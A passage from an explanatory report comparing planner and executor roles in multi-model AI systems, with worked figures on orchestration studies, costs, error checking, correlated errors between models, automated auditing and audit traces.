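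The second result doesn't show that the planners were equally good, because Claude's ten wins in 32 games are compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 18% to 49%. The OpenAI model also changed between the two sets. But Gemini's lead disappeared once its rivals had the same executor, so its planning is very unlikely to have been the main source of that lead. Its written plans had mentioned the winning condition in 58.5% of turns, compared with at most 3.1% for any rival. If this habit had decided the games, Gemini should have kept more of its advantage as a planner.

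A smaller test kept the executor fixed and varied the planner within one family. Over 15 games, Gemini 3.1 planning for Gemini 3 Flash won eight, Flash in both roles won three, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles won four. The stronger planner may have helped, but equal players would split eight to three or wider by chance about 23% of the time. The mixed system cost an estimated $2.80, compared with $6.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

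### Assigning individual failures

Average scores don't show which model caused a particular failure. In *Latent-DARM*, Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by substitution. Their planner was LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing it left to right. The planner wrote short hints for Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary language model, which was also given the question and produced the answer.

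When this pair got a question wrong, Berrayana and colleagues checked how two other pairs did on it. They counted the failure against the planner if Llama succeeded with a plan from an ordinary model, and against the executor if LLaDA succeeded in carrying out its own plan. They did this both for plans sent as text and for a "latent" version, in which a small trained network passed the planner's internal numerical state straight to the executor. The table shows the share of failures assigned to each role.

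| Test | Text: planner | Text: executor | Latent: planner | Latent: executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-1 (easiest mathematics level) | 41.5% | 43.6% | 30.2% | 70.0% |
| DART-5 (hardest mathematics level) | 10.1% | 5.6% | 21.2% | 44.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.5% | 54.6% | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.5% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 27.9% |

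In Berrayana and colleagues' results with text plans, the planner accounts for more failures than the executor on five of the nine tests, and the executor accounts for more on the other four. These figures are more mixed than their claim that most failures come from the planner.

The shares don't have to add up to 100%. On ARC-Challenge the two text figures total 111%, so for at least 11% of the failures either substitution would have worked, and it makes little sense to blame one model. On AIME they total less than 4%, so for at least 96% of the failures neither substitution helped. The planner has the larger AIME figure, but that is little reason to blame it, because a new planner almost never fixed the failure.

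With the latent version, accuracy on DART-5 rose from 27.0% to as much as 54.0%, and the executor's share of failures exceeded the planner's on most tests. Berrayana and colleagues take this as evidence that less of the plan was lost on its way to the executor. However, they trained the connecting network on 35,000 problems with known answers, mostly from the same sources as the tests. The paper also lists small trainable additions to the executor, although it says elsewhere that neither model was fine-tuned. The text version had no comparable training, so some of the gain may come from the training itself.

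Their detailed results also show the effect of swapping each model, which requires no diagnostic. Averaged over the five DART levels, the diffusion planner Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-3B as executor scored 34.9%. Replacing only the planner with LLaDA gave 35.7%, and replacing only the executor with Qwen2.5-7B gave 36.2%. Replacing both gave 44.4%. Testing either change alone would have suggested that the replaced model was not limiting the pair.

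### Training the two roles together

A correct specification can still suit one specialist better than another, so k depends partly on the orchestrator. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of fit in *PilotRL* by using reinforcement learning to train models to plan and to execute. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns higher rewards.

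The training has three stages. The first rewards the model for following plans written by a stronger model, and the second rewards it for writing good plans. The third rewards only correct formatting and success on the whole task, so planning and execution can adapt to each other. For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained two separate copies of the same model, one with the first stage and one with the second.

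| Starting model | One model in both roles | Two separately trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 67.1 |

Another language model judged completion and efficiency on text-based household tasks, word puzzles and mazes, and the scores combine the two. The separate copies scored 5.63% lower on average, a drop of about 3.9 points.

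This doesn't show that one model is better than two, because the separate copies never went through the third stage. Two copies that completed that stage together might have closed the gap. The training records suggest that the fit between planner and executor matters. When the third stage began, the quality score of the plans fell for a while, although success on whole tasks kept rising. Lu and colleagues suspect the planner was adjusting to what the executor could do. Developers who buy an orchestrator from one company and a specialist from another usually can't train them together, so they may lose some performance.

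### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the second model can see and do. In PEAR, the executor was instructed to follow the plan strictly, so a bad plan usually led to a bad result. In Risk, the executor could see the board and decide when to stop an attack, and the game software helped it avoid illegal moves. In Latent-DARM, the executor had the original question and could ignore a poor hint. In the formula, c was probably low in PEAR and higher in the other two.

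The result also depends on which replacement models a study uses. GPT-5-nano is a much weaker planner than GPT-5-mini, whereas the four planners in the second Risk test were all among the stronger models of their time. A study that replaces a strong planner with a weak one, but replaces the executor with one of similar ability, will find that planning matters more, and the opposite choice would favour execution. A fair comparison makes the same swap in both roles, as the PEAR table does, but even then the answer may hold only for those two models.

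The studies also held different things fixed. Ekne gave every planner the same executor, which removed any advantage a model gained from carrying out its own plans. Lu and colleagues kept the starting model the same and changed how it was trained, so their result is more about coordination than ability.

The steel column case is closest to PEAR. The specialist receives only the specification and cannot recover from a wrong load distribution, so c is close to zero. Compressor experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this, since enlarging the model that wrote the summary helped far more than enlarging the one that read it. Attaching the user's original words would raise c only if the specialist were also allowed to question the specification.

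### Small orchestrators, large specialists

Several teams have used a small model as the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator's ability may limit the result. They did so because a small model takes little compute to train, and delegating a problem may not require the ability to solve it.

*OrchMAS* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pairs a trained orchestrator, Qwen3-4B, with a much larger executor, GPT-OSS-120B. The orchestrator reads the question, creates a role such as "researcher" or "math solver", and prompts the executor to answer in that role. It then reads the reply and either prompts the executor again, perhaps in a different role, or gives the final answer, with a limit of five turns. Since one model fills all the expert roles, this is a true pair, although the orchestrator writes its instructions in free text rather than as a typed specification.

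Feng and colleagues trained only the orchestrator. For each question it made several attempts, and the training strengthened those that scored above the group's average. An attempt with any formatting fault received a negative score. A well-formatted attempt was scored by its overlap with the reference answer:

F1 = 2n / (a + b)

Here n is the number of word segments the two answers share, and a and b are the lengths of the two answers in segments. If the reference is "Newport, Wales" and the orchestrator answers "Newport", then F1 = 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

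The next table shows the share of exactly correct answers on three mathematics tests and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The last three rows show the results after Feng and colleagues removed one part of the system.

| System | GSM8K (school problems) | DAPO (hard problems) | MathQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 84.4% | 0% | 29.2% | 21.9% |
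| Qwen3-4B alone, with reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 6.3% | 45.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step reasoning | 84.4% | 22.9% | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| OrchMAS | 97.9% | 56.6% | 72.9% | 53.1% |
| OrchMAS without changing roles | 86.5% | 16.7% | 54.2% | 25.0% |
| OrchMAS without repeated turns | 78.1% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 44.8% |
| OrchMAS without "environment guided execution" | 96.9% | 16.7% | 65.6% | 28.1% |

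The main tables have no row for GPT-OSS-120B alone. OrchMAS had access to this open model, which is far larger than its orchestrator, while every baseline used either the 4-billion-parameter model or GPT-4o-mini. GPT-OSS-120B might have reached 56.6% on the hard problems without an orchestrator, so the gain can't be credited to orchestration.

The ablations show that the parts of the system depend on one another, but not that the whole system is better than its executor alone. Not every removal lowered scores, since removing repeated turns slightly raised the exact scores on two sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/96, which suggests tests of only 96 questions, so the difference between 97.9% and 96.9% on GSM8K is probably a single answer. The paper doesn't explain exactly what replaced "environment guided execution".

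*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing comparison. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter model that directs seven workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, it writes up to five steps, each with a subtask, the worker assigned to it, and the earlier answers that worker may see. For a programming question, it assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to write the code with access to the first model's answer.

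Training used 960 problems. A plan that software couldn't read scored 0, a readable plan with a wrong final answer scored 0.5, and a right answer scored 1. Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but made little use of collaboration. Later, it assigned some workers to plan and others to check and refine the answers.

Across seven tests of mathematics, coding, science and general reasoning, the Conductor averaged 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, its best single worker. Part of that lead could come from knowing which worker suits which kind of question, since choosing the best worker for each test in hindsight would have averaged 75.8%. The Conductor beat that by about 1.5 points, so it also gained something from choosing different workers within a test, dividing questions or making several calls. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8%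 for the best worker.

These results suggest that an orchestrator can be much weaker at solving problems than the models it directs. But the experiments used a pool of specialists. A pair has only one, so its orchestrator can't gain anything from choosing between specialists.

*SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows that an untrained orchestrator can score lower than one of its specialists working alone. The orchestrator, Qwen3-VL-8B, had access to 16 commercial models. At each step, it either sent a subquestion to one of them or submitted an answer. On 240 science questions, many of which require reading a figure, the system scored 40.0% without training. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models it could call, scored 52.9% alone.

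Ordinary reinforcement learning would have been expensive, because every delegation is a paid call to another company's model. Guo and colleagues therefore built a tree of alternative decisions for each training question, so that many attempts could share the same early calls. They scored each decision by comparing it with the alternatives at the same point:

R = Q − V

Q is the average success rate of the attempts that followed the decision, and V is the average Q over all the options tried at that point. If 75% of attempts succeeded after a figure was sent to Gemini, and the average over the options was 50%, the decision scored 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A decision with the same success rate as its alternatives scored zero and gave the model nothing to learn from, so the method was designed to find options that differed.

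After 12 rounds of training on 176 questions, the system scored 56.7% in one run and averaged 55.2% over five. That average is 2.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's score, or about five questions out of 240. Running the system on the whole test cost $10.42, which is less than querying any one of the leading models repeatedly and taking a vote, but 75% more than querying Gemini 3 Pro once.

The test may also have favoured delegation. Guo and colleagues limited one set of 94 questions to those that at least one of five leading models had solved. All five were in the orchestrator's pool, so a right answer was available if the orchestrator could find it. On the other set, which they did not filter, at least one model was right on 89% of the questions, while the trained system scored 49.3%. Some of that 89% must be lucky guesses, but the gap suggests that choosing and combining answers was a major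 limit. The orchestrator does not check the facts in the replies, so a confident wrong answer from a specialist can become the final answer.

### A large orchestrator with cheaper workers

Companies also use the reverse arrangement, with an expensive model directing cheaper ones that do most of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 directing several Claude Sonnet 5 workers. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, this system scored 96% as high as Fable 5 alone, at 46% of the cost.

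Anthropic also recommends an "advisor" arrangement, in which Sonnet 5 does the work and consults Fable 5 about once per task. According to The Decoder, this arrangement achieves 92% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, at 63% of the cost. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that Fable 5 is more useful as an orchestrator than as an advisor. They also don't show how well the pair would do with Sonnet 5 as the orchestrator and Fable 5 as the worker, a comparison that would reveal which role needs the stronger model.

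The BrowseComp result suggests that using cheaper workers reduces accuracy only slightly on that task. Much of the work is reading, and the planner can tell a worker to search again if it returns nothing useful. The planner has no similar sign that a failure probability is wrong.

The saving also depends on prices. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newest Fable model costs $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 cost the same as Fable 5.1 and both systems used the same number of tokens, a cost of 46% would mean that Fable 5 still handled about a third of the work. At the newer price, the same division would cost about 49% as much as using Fable alone.

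Task size probably matters more. According to claudefa.st, an independent blog, each BrowseComp problem involves reading roughly 31 million tokens, and delegation can cost more than it saves on smaller tasks. For a request as short as the column's, an expensive orchestrator would do most of the work just by writing the specification, so a cheaper specialist could save little.

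## How checking is divided between the two models

A pair needs checks that can reveal silent errors. The orchestrator has the user's request, the specialist has the details of the calculation, and ordinary software can compare fields or rerun a program. None of them has all the information, so the errors each can find depend on what it receives as well as on how capable it is.

### Who can check what

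The table divides the checking of a quantitative answer into seven duties. The last column lists errors that can remain even if the check works as intended.

| Duty | Who or what can check it | What that checker cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the request | The orchestrator, a separate model with the user's original words, or the user | A model cannot see what the user meant but did not write. The user may not recognise a wrong technical term. |
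| Completeness | Software, for empty fields; a model that compares the specification with the request, for missing requirements | Software cannot see a requirement that has no field. A model may not think of a fact that neither text mentions. |
| Units and ranges | Software | A wrong value with the right unit and a normal size |
| Choice of method | The specialist, a second method run for comparison, or an engineer | None of them can tell from the specification alone that it describes the wrong problem. |
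| Arithmetic | A solver or a second program | A wrong formula or a wrong input |
| Plausibility of the result | Either model, or an engineer who knows similar cases | An error that leaves the result within the usual range |
| Wording of the reply | Software, for whether each number matches the calculation; the orchestrator, for the explanation | Software cannot see whether the number was right in the first place. The orchestrator cannot see what the specialist left out of its message. |

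*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of a model's written reasoning in a similar way. A language model breaks the reasoning into segments at five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. Programs check segments such as arithmetic and tool calls. Language models check those that need judgement, except for the hardest, which people check. Several auditors vote on each segment, and a weighted count of the segments that pass determines whether the whole chain passes.

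In their calculations, Huang and colleagues assume that programs never err, models err on 5% of segments and honest people err on 30%. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of five model auditors is wrong on only about 0.12% of segments if their errors are independent, but on 5% if they all make the same mistakes.

The measured improvement was smaller. On 200 samples of reasoning with known errors, TRUST's verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of models and 67.7% for the best single model. The best single model was wrong on about a third of the samples, far more than the assumed 5%, although that assumption applies to single segments.

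In a small test, fifteen doctoral students in computer science audited ten school mathematics problems alongside models and programs. The combined system had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. When Huang and colleagues cut the reasoning at random or into fixed lengths instead of by its logical structure, the score fell to 0.40. Ten problems are too few for precise figures, but the drop suggests that auditors need segments that make sense on their own.

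### Checking against the wrong specification

A specialist can check its work by comparing the result with what the specification requires. Let S be the specification it received and F the correct way to calculate an answer from a specification. The result y passes if

y = F(S)

If the orchestrator specifies S when the request called for S*, the right answer is F(S*), but a specialist that calculates F(S) correctly will still pass its own work. Checking with a second method doesn't help, because that method also starts from S. For example, if the column's specification wrongly described the load as normally distributed, a Monte Carlo simulation would roughly confirm the first-order result, and both would be wrong.

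To find such an error, the checker needs the original request. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou et al., 2026) includes this check in a system for open-ended engineering problems. An Analyzer extracts the variables, constraints and objectives, and a Modeler turns them into a program. Before a solver runs the program, a Verifier checks its meaning, the completeness of its constraints, and its data against the original problem. The Verifier must reject a program that maximises a cost it should minimise, omits a physical law or changes the user's data. It should accept a program that expresses the same problem differently, so that the agents don't waste time on harmless variations.

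Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 53 problems in areas such as scheduling and control. With GPT-4o, it produced feasible solutions to 34 of them. A feasible solution used the given data and met every mandatory constraint. Programs tested the constraints, and human experts confirmed the results. Feasibility dropped sharply without the Verifier, as inconsistent data and missing constraints went undetected. Each test used one underlying model for the whole system, so the Verifier's benefit came from an additional check with access to the problem rather than from a different model's knowledge.

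When a check finds a problem, it also matters which agent the system sends it to. EngiAgent has a coordinator that can return a problem to whichever agent seems responsible. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the coordinator with a fixed sequence of steps, the number of feasible solutions fell from 34 to 25. A specialist in a pair would need a similar way to return problems to the orchestrator.

Reading a finished answer is a weaker check. DS-Agent, an earlier data-science system that Zhou and colleagues adapted for comparison, used GPT-4o to give numerical answers to 33 of the 53 problems, but only three answers were feasible. Language-model judges often gave infeasible solutions high scores because the solutions were well written. Zhou and colleagues mention high-scoring solutions that broke energy conservation or exceeded a device's capacity. A plausibility check should therefore test such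 limits numerically wherever possible.

### The value of one check

A check can do harm as well as good, because a false alarm may lead a model to "correct" something that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the reliability of one checked step:

p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The terms are:

- p, the probability that the result is right before the check;
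- p', the probability that it is right after the check and any repair;
- c, the catch rate, or the probability that the checker flags a wrong result;
- r, the fix rate, or the probability that a flagged error is then repaired;
- f, the false-alarm rate, or the probability that the checker flags a right result;
- b, the breakage rate, or the probability that a false alarm leads to damage to correct work.

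The first part of the formula counts right results that stay right, and the second counts wrong results that the system catches and repairs. The check improves reliability only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

As the original work gets better, there are fewer errors to repair and more correct results to damage. Suppose the system repairs 15% of errors. If 90% of the original results are correct, checking introduces more errors than it repairs once it damages more than about 1.7% of the correct results. If 99% are correct, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

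Dastidar applied the formula to Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, using 400 spreadsheet tasks from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each spreadsheet, and LibreOffice recalculated its formulas. Separate code read back the values, and a small trained model called Leni-Cell-S compared them with the task. If Leni-Cell-S flagged a discrepancy, Opus tried to fix it. The roles differ from those in an orchestrator and specialist pair because the general model does the work and the specialist checks it.

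The check ran on 397 of the tasks:

| | Result right | Result wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker approved | 357 | 32 |
| Checker flagged | 0 | 8, of which 6 were repaired |

The catch rate was therefore 8/40, or 0.20, and the fix rate 6/8, or 0.75. Before any repairs, 359 of the 400 results were right, so p was 0.8975. With no false alarms, the formula gives

p' = 0.8975 + 0.1025 × 0.20 × 0.75 ≈ 0.913

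This is a gain of about 1.5 percentage points, which matches the six rescued tasks out of 400. The match only confirms that the counts add up; it doesn't test the formula, because c and r come from the same tasks.

The checker raised no false alarms on 357 correct results, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%. Even if the rate were that high and every false alarm damaged a result, the check would still have gained about 0.6 points. According to the paper, 26 tasks entered a second round after the agent had changed its output, but the checker flagged only eight, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

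The table also shows why a checker's overall accuracy is misleading. Leni-Cell-S gave the right verdict on about 92% of the tasks, but a checker that approved everything would have scored 90%. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem with auditors who approve every segment, since 70% to 85% of segments are usually correct. They propose planting known errors to expose such auditors. A developer could test a pair by changing the load distribution in some specifications and counting how many changes the checker notices.

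For Leni, a better catch rate would help most. If the checker had flagged all 40 errors and the fix rate had stayed the same, the system would have rescued another 24 tasks, or six percentage points. A perfect fix rate with the old catch rate would have added only two tasks.

Errors also accumulate over several steps. If each of ten dependent steps is right 95% of the time, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Catching and repairing 15% of the errors at each step would raise that to about 65%. For this reason, Dastidar expected checking to help more on longer tasks, but the company's tests don't confirm it. On GAIA, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, the check added only about one point, measured against an internal estimate.

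### Where Leni's improvement came from

Most of Leni's improvement on the spreadsheet tasks did not come from the separate check:

| System | Tasks right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 321 of 400 | 80.25% |
| With Leni's prompts and scaffolding | 359 of 400 | 89.75% |
| With the separate check as well | 365 of 400 | 91.25% |

The prompts and scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, account for 9.5 of the 11 percentage points. Opus already checked its own work in this configuration. The figure for Opus alone comes from a public leaderboard rather than a run on Leni's own software, so the 9.5 points may include other differences between the two set-ups.

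When Dastidar gave the comparison back to Opus, the model that had edited the spreadsheets, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar's explanation is that a model asked to check cells it has just written tends to justify them.

That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The result comes from a single run, and the difference of four tasks is one percentage point. The paper advises readers to treat differences below about three points as unresolved. Nobody tried a general model from another company as the checker, so the small model may have done better because it had not written the spreadsheet or because Leni had trained it for this job. It also wasn't fully independent of Opus, since its training used explanations written by Opus 4.6.

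Another checker in Leni examines the premises of a request before the system answers. This is similar to the orchestrator's context verification. A small trained model breaks the question into claims and classifies each as valid, unrecognisable or real but misapplied. If a claim appears invented, the main model explains the problem and suggests what the user may have meant.

The test was BullshitBench, a set of 100 professional-sounding questions with fabricated premises, such as a method that does not exist. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, Leni rejected 98% of the premises, compared with 91% for Sonnet alone. With Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 87%. Three language models judged the answers, one from the same family as the tested models. Moving the classification from the small model to the main one lowered the rejection rate by four to five percentage points.

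A premise checker that rejected everything would also score well on this test, so Dastidar ran a control with 100 legitimate expert questions. Leni rejected none of them, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3.6% for questions of that kind. The control questions were difficult but did not imitate the style of the fabricated ones, so it is unclear whether Leni would reject a question about a real but obscure method that sounds invented.

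Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni, the company that built the system, trained the checkers and ran the evaluations for these results. Nobody has replicated the results independently. The company has published its run records, but the trained models and production prompts are private. An earlier company report gave Leni 77.6% on GAIA by mixing single attempts with the best of several, and Dastidar's paper corrects this to 75.2%. The paper also acknowledges that it lacks a comparison in which Opus uses the same amount of computation to make several attempts at each task, so some of the benefit attributed to the check could come from trying again.

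### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

Using a different model as the checker helps only if it catches errors that the original model missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

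When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong when its own answers were incorrect. If a small specialist checks a larger orchestrator, some of the specialist's objections may be wrong for the same reason.

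Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

A = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the more accurate model errs only where the other does, 5% get past both, and comparing the two would reveal none of the more accurate model's errors.

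Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity as well as its output. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

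The formula shows why a lower correlation helped so little. If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but replacing the weaker model with one that accepts 5% lowers the share to 2.0%. A developer choosing a checker should therefore consider its accuracy before considering which company made it. The models in this study judged fixed statements without extended reasoning, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output.

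Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models, in separate questions, whether β is above the target and whether it is at or below the target. If both models answer "yes" to both questions, each has made an error. After correcting for a tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors shared in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. The method can't reveal an error that both models make consistently.

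More checkers add less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. Two judges with the same correlation would count as 1.44 votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only about 2.6.

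When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. On this set of sentences, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member alone scored 71.8%. On another set, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. These tests counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so the figures may not carry over to calculations with a single correct result.

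Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested problems that are closer to calculation. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.1% to 2.3%. Every model tested failed on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can't be right when all of them are wrong, so its accuracy on Chen's mathematics problems could not exceed 94.8%. A check that runs a solver or sends the work back with new information doesn't have this limit, because it can lead to an answer that none of the models gave at first.

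Models can also favour their own work. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B approved its own reasoning 44.4 percentage points more often than another model's. It was also the most accurate auditor in that test, at 60.9% compared with 34.1% for the whole TRUST system, so removing the bias would not necessarily preserve the accuracy.

### One model auditing another's work

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) reports tests of CrossAudit, a system in which the auditing model must come from a different company from the model that did the work. Ordinary software first checks whatever it can verify, and the auditor then reads the work and decides whether anything should block it.

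In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs, and Dong kept only those that passed a set of visible tests. A larger set of hidden tests then showed that 110 of these programs were defective and 910 were correct. The auditor, gpt-5.6-terra, read all the defective programs and a sample of 150 correct ones. One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight independent readings together flagged 30.0% of them, along with 16.0% of the sampled correct programs.

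At those rates, eight readings of the whole set would flag 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones. If the model that wrote the programs could repair three-quarters of the defective ones flagged, it would fix about 25. But if it also broke more than about one in six of the correct programs flagged, it would do more harm than good. A checker with these rates may still be useful if a person reviews its flags, but letting a model act on every flag would be risky.

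The first three groups of auditors, including gpt-5.6-terra, never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models reviewed those 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests expected. An auditor can't reliably tell from such a specification whether a program is defective.

The study doesn't settle whether an auditor from another company is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is from the same company as the model that wrote the programs. Over eight readings, it flagged only four of the defective programs, compared with 33 for gpt-5.6-terra, but it also flagged far fewer correct ones. When Dong counted every comment, not just blocking ones, Sonnet commented on 59.1% of the defective programs and gpt-5.6-terra on 34.5%. The two models also ran with different sampling settings.

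Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, raised the number of defective programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. After one round of repairs, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the uncertainty range includes zero, so it is unclear whether the higher catch rate led to more working programs.

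The auditor also needed a task description that matched the part of the work it was judging. In a test with scientific code, each program carried out one step of a larger problem. When the task described the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because they did not solve the rest of it. After Dong rewrote the task to cover only the single step, the auditor flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but it also flagged fewer of the defective ones (72.8%, down from 87.7%). An orchestrator could likewise flag a specialist's correct calculation if it compares that partial result with the user's whole request.

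Two further tests compared the auditor with ordinary software. In one, each report of a scientific result cited the source file and line for every number, and software checked the citations. The software flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their sources, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a value should be 1 where the report gave 1,000.

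The other test used tables of scientific data with deliberate faults, such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables, and the auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112. The auditor noticed, for example, that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. It missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, faults that are easier to find by comparing all the rows. The program flagged none of the 140 correct tables, and the auditor flagged four.

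The auditor flagged 12 of the 74 reports that Dong had prepared as correct, but a review found that eight of the objections were justified. Anyone measuring a false-alarm rate should therefore read the flags before counting them as mistakes. Another weakness of the study is that an AI agent, Claude, designed, ran and analysed the experiments under Dong's direction, and models made all the ratings that required judgement. However, tests determined which programs counted as defective.

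### Repairing answers or withholding them

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six kinds of check for systems that extract records. Voting among models and asking a model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Replacing a model's output with a deterministic lookup, where software retrieves the value from a reliable source, helped more.

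A system that withholds flagged answers can have higher accuracy than one that tries to repair them, even if it delivers fewer correct answers. Leni tried to repair the eight results its checker flagged and released 397 results in total, of which 363, or 91.4%, were right. If it had withheld those eight, it would have released 389, of which 357, or 91.8%, were right. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield, the amount of usable output, instead of accuracy alone.

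For a safety calculation, withholding a doubtful answer may still be the right choice, especially if an engineer then reviews it. The engineer would need the original request as well as the specialist's working. InfoQ's benchmark also found that the initial extraction step limited the whole system's yield, so it recommends improving extraction before adding more checks. In an orchestrator and specialist pair, that means improving the specification first.

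## What an auditor can reconstruct

Checks let some errors through, so someone may have to examine an answer long after the pair delivered it. Suppose the orchestrator recorded the column's Gumbel-distributed load as normally distributed, and the pair reported a reliability index β of 3.50 instead of 2.66. A year later, another engineer gets the lower value and asks where the higher one came from. The engineer has to find the explanation in the trace, the stored record of the messages, code, inputs and results behind the calculation.

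### What the trace must hold

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it about the column |
|---|---|
| The original request | The user specified a Gumbel load |
| The specification and every change to it | The orchestrator entered a normal load, and when |
| Each model's version, settings and full prompt | What the orchestrator and the specialist each received |
| The code and its inputs | Which formula and numbers the solver used |
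| The solver's output, including any errors | The script ran and returned 3.50 |
| Every check, passed or failed | Whether anything compared the specification with the request |
| Human approvals and what the person saw | Whether the user saw the load's distribution before approving the method |

Many logs keep only what each model wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) explains that such a log shows the order of events but not the information each component had when it acted. An auditor who finds a normally distributed load in the script could not tell whether the specialist received that distribution or substituted it for another. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, also stores each component's prompt, the history visible to it, its configuration and any tool results that the software added. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from using these full traces for failure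 attribution, which means identifying the component and step that caused a wrong answer.

A hand-off makes the necessary inputs easier to isolate. The specialist receives only its own instructions, the orchestrator's message and whatever it looks up, so those records contain all the information it had about the case. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to every step of a plan. Each step receives only the inputs specified in the plan and has a fixed address, such as 1.2.3, so an auditor can look up exactly what it received. A developer can also store a single model's whole context, but the auditor must then work out which parts of a long conversation mattered.

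The trace should also show which kind of failure occurred. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) distinguishes four results: a failed call to a model, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement of "unclear", and a question that the system's rules cannot settle. If a log recorded all four as "no result", an auditor could not tell a network fault from a missing fact about the load.

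### Reading, recomputing, replaying and changing a run

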